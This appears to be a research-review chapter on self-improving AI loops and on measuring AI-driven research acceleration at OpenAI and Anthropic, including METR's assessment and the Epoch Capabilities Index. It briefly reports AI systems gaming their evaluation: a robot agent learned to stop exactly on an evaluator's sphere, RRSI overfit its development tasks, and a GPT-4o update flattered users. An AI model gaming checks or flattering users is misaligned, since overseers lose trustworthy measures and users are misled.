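The other three matched tests in the census gave mixed or narrower results. STOP's rewritten improver helped only with the strongest of its language models. Sivia, a system that learns to draw, did better with its learned method of updating skills than with its initial one. In MASS, where one model is the agent, the evaluator and the optimiser, scores from language-model judges rose, but scores on two benchmarks that check answers by running code did not improve.

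### Gains that didn't carry over

Chen and colleagues found that 24 of 114 eligible studies reported development gains that an audit confirmed only partly or not at all. This isn't a failure rate, because most studies don't report both development and audit scores in a way that would reveal such a gap.

*ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model to interpret electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In each round, the system examines the model's errors on 3,000 feedback questions and assembles three alternative sets of 10,000 new training questions. It then trains a copy of the model on each set and keeps the copy that does best on separate selection questions. Seven external benchmarks provide an independent check on whether the model has improved.

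| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in error rate on the feedback questions, in percentage points | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Gain in average score on the external benchmarks, in points | 13.07 | 3.01 | 0.38 |

The system improved at a nearly steady rate on the feedback questions, but by the third round it had almost stopped improving on the external benchmarks. Four of the seven benchmark scores fell in that round, one by only 0.15 points. The average after the first round had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the final gain of 0.38 points is too small to distinguish from noise.

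The gains didn't level off on every test. Accuracy on another set of electrocardiogram questions, which the average didn't include, rose by 7.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points in the three rounds. Each round added the same number of questions to the collection, so the second round doubled it and the third increased it by only half. Some slowdown would therefore be unsurprising even if the system chose its questions equally well every time.

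RRSI, a system that evolves the code and instructions around a language model, includes restrictions meant to stop its changes from overfitting to the development tasks. Without them, it reached the highest development score of any version tested, 92.8, but averaged only 40.3 on unfamiliar kinds of task, within a point of the score before any evolution. Choosing a version by development score alone would therefore have selected one whose gains barely transferred.

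The Mendel Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, kept more of its gain on benchmarks it hadn't used for evolution. Evolution raised its accuracy on 60 programming exercises from 50.8% to 93.2%, a gain of 42.4 percentage points. The same agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two new benchmarks of real software problems. These benchmarks are harder, so smaller gains were to be expected, and the improvement was still useful. An agent evolved with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method lost 3.4 points on one of them.

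In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), Chen and colleagues describe a robot that never completed its target task in 123 rounds, although individual skills kept passing their tests. After each failure, a coding agent proposed a new skill or asked for another AI model to help. The system accepted a skill only after it had passed replays of earlier attempts, trials in new scenes and a separate task.

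Part of the trouble was the evaluator, which used an imaginary sphere to judge whether the robot had reached an object. The agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Only people could change the evaluator, and they made about two repairs to the system's supporting code for every accepted skill. Some repairs helped immediately. For example, once the evaluator reported that no camera could see the target, the agent stopped trying its old approach and asked for a model that could choose a better viewpoint.

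### Why a loop levels off

These loops slowed or failed for different reasons, and the shape of a curve rarely reveals which one. Changing one part of the loop after progress has stopped can often identify the reason.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The measure | use a harder or more accurate test | progress resumes, or the new test shows that it never stopped |
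| The model's ability | put a stronger model in the same loop | gains return with the same test and budget |
| Too little computing | raise the budget for each round | gains return with the same model and test |
| Easy gains used up | give early and late improvers both an early and a late system | both gain much from the early system and little from the late one |

The robot's evaluator is the clearest case of a faulty measure, because repairing it changed what the agent tried next. A measure can also reach its maximum and stop registering further gains, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine's fixed reviewer did when it accepted every paper. Measures can also become less accurate, as R-Zero's labels did.

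STOP failed with weaker language models, which suggests that its gains depend on the model's ability. MetaRSI's gains most likely shrank because the easy ones ran out. They shrank whether or not the improver was revised, although the better improver got more from the same system. The experiment doesn't rule out the other causes, because every term used the same model and budget.

It is harder to tell what limited the gains in ECG-RSI. The model's falling error rate on the feedback questions shows that it could still learn, so its ability probably wasn't the main limit. The feedback questions may have stopped representing what the external benchmarks test, or 10,000 new questions may have been too few by the third round. Repeating that round with 20,000 or 40,000 questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

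AIDE²'s main run ended at 0.778 and the two sides of the ignition test at 0.780 and 0.782, even though the improvers were different. That suggests a limit outside the improver, perhaps in the tasks, the language model or the budget. If so, a better improver would not have shown up in the final grades. Srikanth and colleagues found that, at the budgets they set, the more expensive language models they tried did no better than the one they used. Giving the research agents a stronger model might therefore make little difference unless the budget for each task also increased.

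## How is progress judged when AI helps to build its successors?

In the largest loop, AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. Unlike the loops described so far, this one has no written rule for keeping a change, and no single score determines whether a new model is better than the last. Researchers could usually run the earlier loops again, but a company usually trains each major model only once, with contributions from many people and AI agents.

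OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's use of AI, describes how its researchers improve models. They design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. Agents now do much of this work. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. But people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

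Developers can answer some of these questions by measuring time, such as whether AlphaEvolve's faster code shortened Gemini's training, but they can't decide that way whether a new training method is worth a month of the company's computing.

### What does the selecting

Early experiments often rely on training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −log p, or 0.69 for a probability of a half and 1.39 for a quarter. Researchers can train two small models on the same text and keep the design with the lower average loss. This test is quick and precise, but it treats all words alike, so a model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting either commas or proofs.

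Later choices depend more on benchmarks and on which answers users prefer, and these can conflict with the judgement of people who know the model well. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Part of the training reward had come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the update's behaviour was slightly off, but that the company released it because it had done well on benchmarks and in trials with users.

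Revenue is a slower form of selection, because it determines how much computing a company can buy for its next model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also treats it as a measure of progress, because customers pay for what they find useful. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in part of 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. This can happen even if neither company is accelerating. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined growth is 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

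### How much of the work AI does

The companies have begun to publish figures on AI's part in their research. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic also reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. For the second quarter, it had given a figure of eight times, but cautioned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Anthropic may have counted code somewhat differently for the two figures. But its research is unlikely to have sped up more than fivefold in one quarter, as the figures would imply if the amount of code measured research progress.

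Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that the code counts are still informative. Under several standard economic models, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a broader measure. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company built it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its narrowest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated its automation on a scale from no AI involvement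 to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work with full autonomy, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

This index covers work that line counts miss, but it measures who does the work, not what the work achieves. It also depends on a threshold, so if many tasks moved from just below "AI-led" to just above it, the share would jump even though the work had changed only a little. And one Claude is rating another's contribution, which carries the risks of self-judgement described earlier.

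OpenAI instead measures how often agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. A second *Research acceleration* report (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

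Success rates measure research progress more directly than code counts do, but they cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents. If researchers give better agents harder tasks, the rate can stay flat while the agents improve. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person reduces this problem, though two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. Agents may also need help to succeed. In OpenAI's September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

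Asking researchers how much AI helps them is simpler but less reliable. In a METR (2026) survey of AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates suggested that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In a separate review, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

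### More code than finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 study led by a researcher named He, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and colleagues later reversed no larger a share of them than before, which is some reassurance about quality. But the order made the number of changes a target, and a change that is never reversed may still have been unnecessary, so activity may have grown more than useful results.

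The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the 180% figure, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

One reason for such a gap is that coding is only part of the job. Suppose coding takes half the time on a project, and AI makes it eight times faster. The project then takes 50% + 6.25% = 56.25% of the original time, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. The other work now fills 89% of the schedule, so even instant coding would save little more. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and says computing may become a tighter limit.

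In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a forum post about OpenAI's charts, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that in the November figures, researchers' use of AI had risen about 900% since July and lines of code had climbed steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 treats this as evidence against a large speed-up. It could also mean that researchers were running bigger or better-chosen experiments, which a count wouldn't show.

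### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A more direct approach is to measure the models that the research produces. One benchmark is rarely enough, because models improve until they answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. It assumes that a model with capability C gets a share of a benchmark right equal to

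score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. The table shows three imaginary models on two benchmarks, with a = 0.1.

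| Model | Capability | Score on an easy benchmark (D = 100) | Score on a hard benchmark (D = 150) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 120 | 88% | 5% |
| Second | 140 | 98% | 27% |
| Third | 160 | 99.8% | 73% |

The third model is as far ahead of the second as the second is ahead of the first, but the easy benchmark barely separates the second and third. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

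The index is explicit, and adding a new benchmark needn't change what it measures very much. But its unit has no meaning outside the statistical model that produced it. Suppose the best score rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, so that progress appears to double in speed. A different assumption about task difficulty could compress the upper part of the scale and turn the 20 points into 12. Progress across the same AI models would then appear only 1.2 times as fast in the second year as in the first. The index also includes only tasks that somebody can grade, which leaves out much of what a senior researcher does.

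OpenAI's November report includes a version of this index, OpenAI ECI, among its measures of research output. Anthropic's version, AECI, became the main public evidence in the most thorough outside study of such a loop.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company is improving its models, and how much of that is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

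METR compared progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress, where 1 is the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

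The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The second row comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

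The estimate of acceleration also depends on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding recent internal models raises it from about 1.7 to 1.9, so anyone who had seen only the public models would have found less acceleration.

METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. But readers currently have to trust METR's judgement on the most important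 points, and the METR team wasn't unanimous.

This uncertainty matters in practice because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. According to Brinsa, the company's private estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. A threshold of two is hard to apply when reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

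### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this claim does not cover compute used for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more computing to test their ideas. He uses a model in which

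rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, labour alone would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. Doubling both labour and research compute would also double it, but much of the acceleration would then be attributed to the compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. The argument rests on incentives and a simple formula. METR saw internal data that Tadepalli didn't, but part of METR's reasoning is redacted.

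The same kind of model can explain a surprisingly high figure from Anthropic, whose staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal AI model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling overall progress might require speeding up researchers' labour roughly tenfold, because training compute and experiments also limit progress and the easiest ideas are found first. The polls are very loose evidence, but their result is consistent with overall progress only doubling.

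None of this shows whether the loop will keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson sees strong evidence for the first step but thinks a shortage of computing could still weaken the second. Staff, computing and methods all changed along with the models between the two periods METR compared, so its study can't isolate the effect of a better improver as a swap test would.

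### Judgement and checkable results

People have often made progress before they had a good measure of it. Early thermometers came before any settled definition of temperature. Their makers started from the rough judgement that some things feel hotter than others, found that thermometers agreed with one another better than people judging by touch did, and then used thermometers to correct those judgements. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, didn't propose a scale independent of any particular substance until 1848. AI research may be able to progress in the same way. Benchmarks, customers' opinions and experienced researchers' judgements are each unreliable, but people can use each to correct the others and replace a measure when it stops being useful.

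The comparison also shows that such a process requires independent measures. Mercury and air expand for different reasons, so agreement between mercury and air thermometers was evidence that both tracked temperature. Agreement between measures that share a bias is much weaker evidence. A loop in which Claude writes the code, describes the work and rates its own contribution has fewer independent checks than a physics laboratory, although bad measures can survive for a long time in human science too.

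On the other reading, the loop will move quickly where people can check the results and slowly elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. The published measures partly fit this view, since the strongest evidence for acceleration comes from well-specified tasks. OpenAI's results fit it less neatly, because agents failed at most of the inference code tasks even though tests can show whether such code works and how fast it runs.

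The two readings differ most over whether AI can choose what to investigate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2026 that gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own experiments, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the experimental setup, but even though people had already chosen the questions, they did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and abandoning an approach that had failed.

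OpenAI's completion rates show that agents have improved since then, but the companies' own data still point to the same weakness. In OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

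Running more experiments can partly make up for choosing them poorly. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. If each idea has a 5% chance of working, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and 40 attempts have an 87% chance, even if nobody's judgement improves. This works only if a small test can reveal which idea succeeded. If an idea's value becomes clear only in a full-scale training run, a company can't afford 40 attempts, so someone has to choose which ideas to try.
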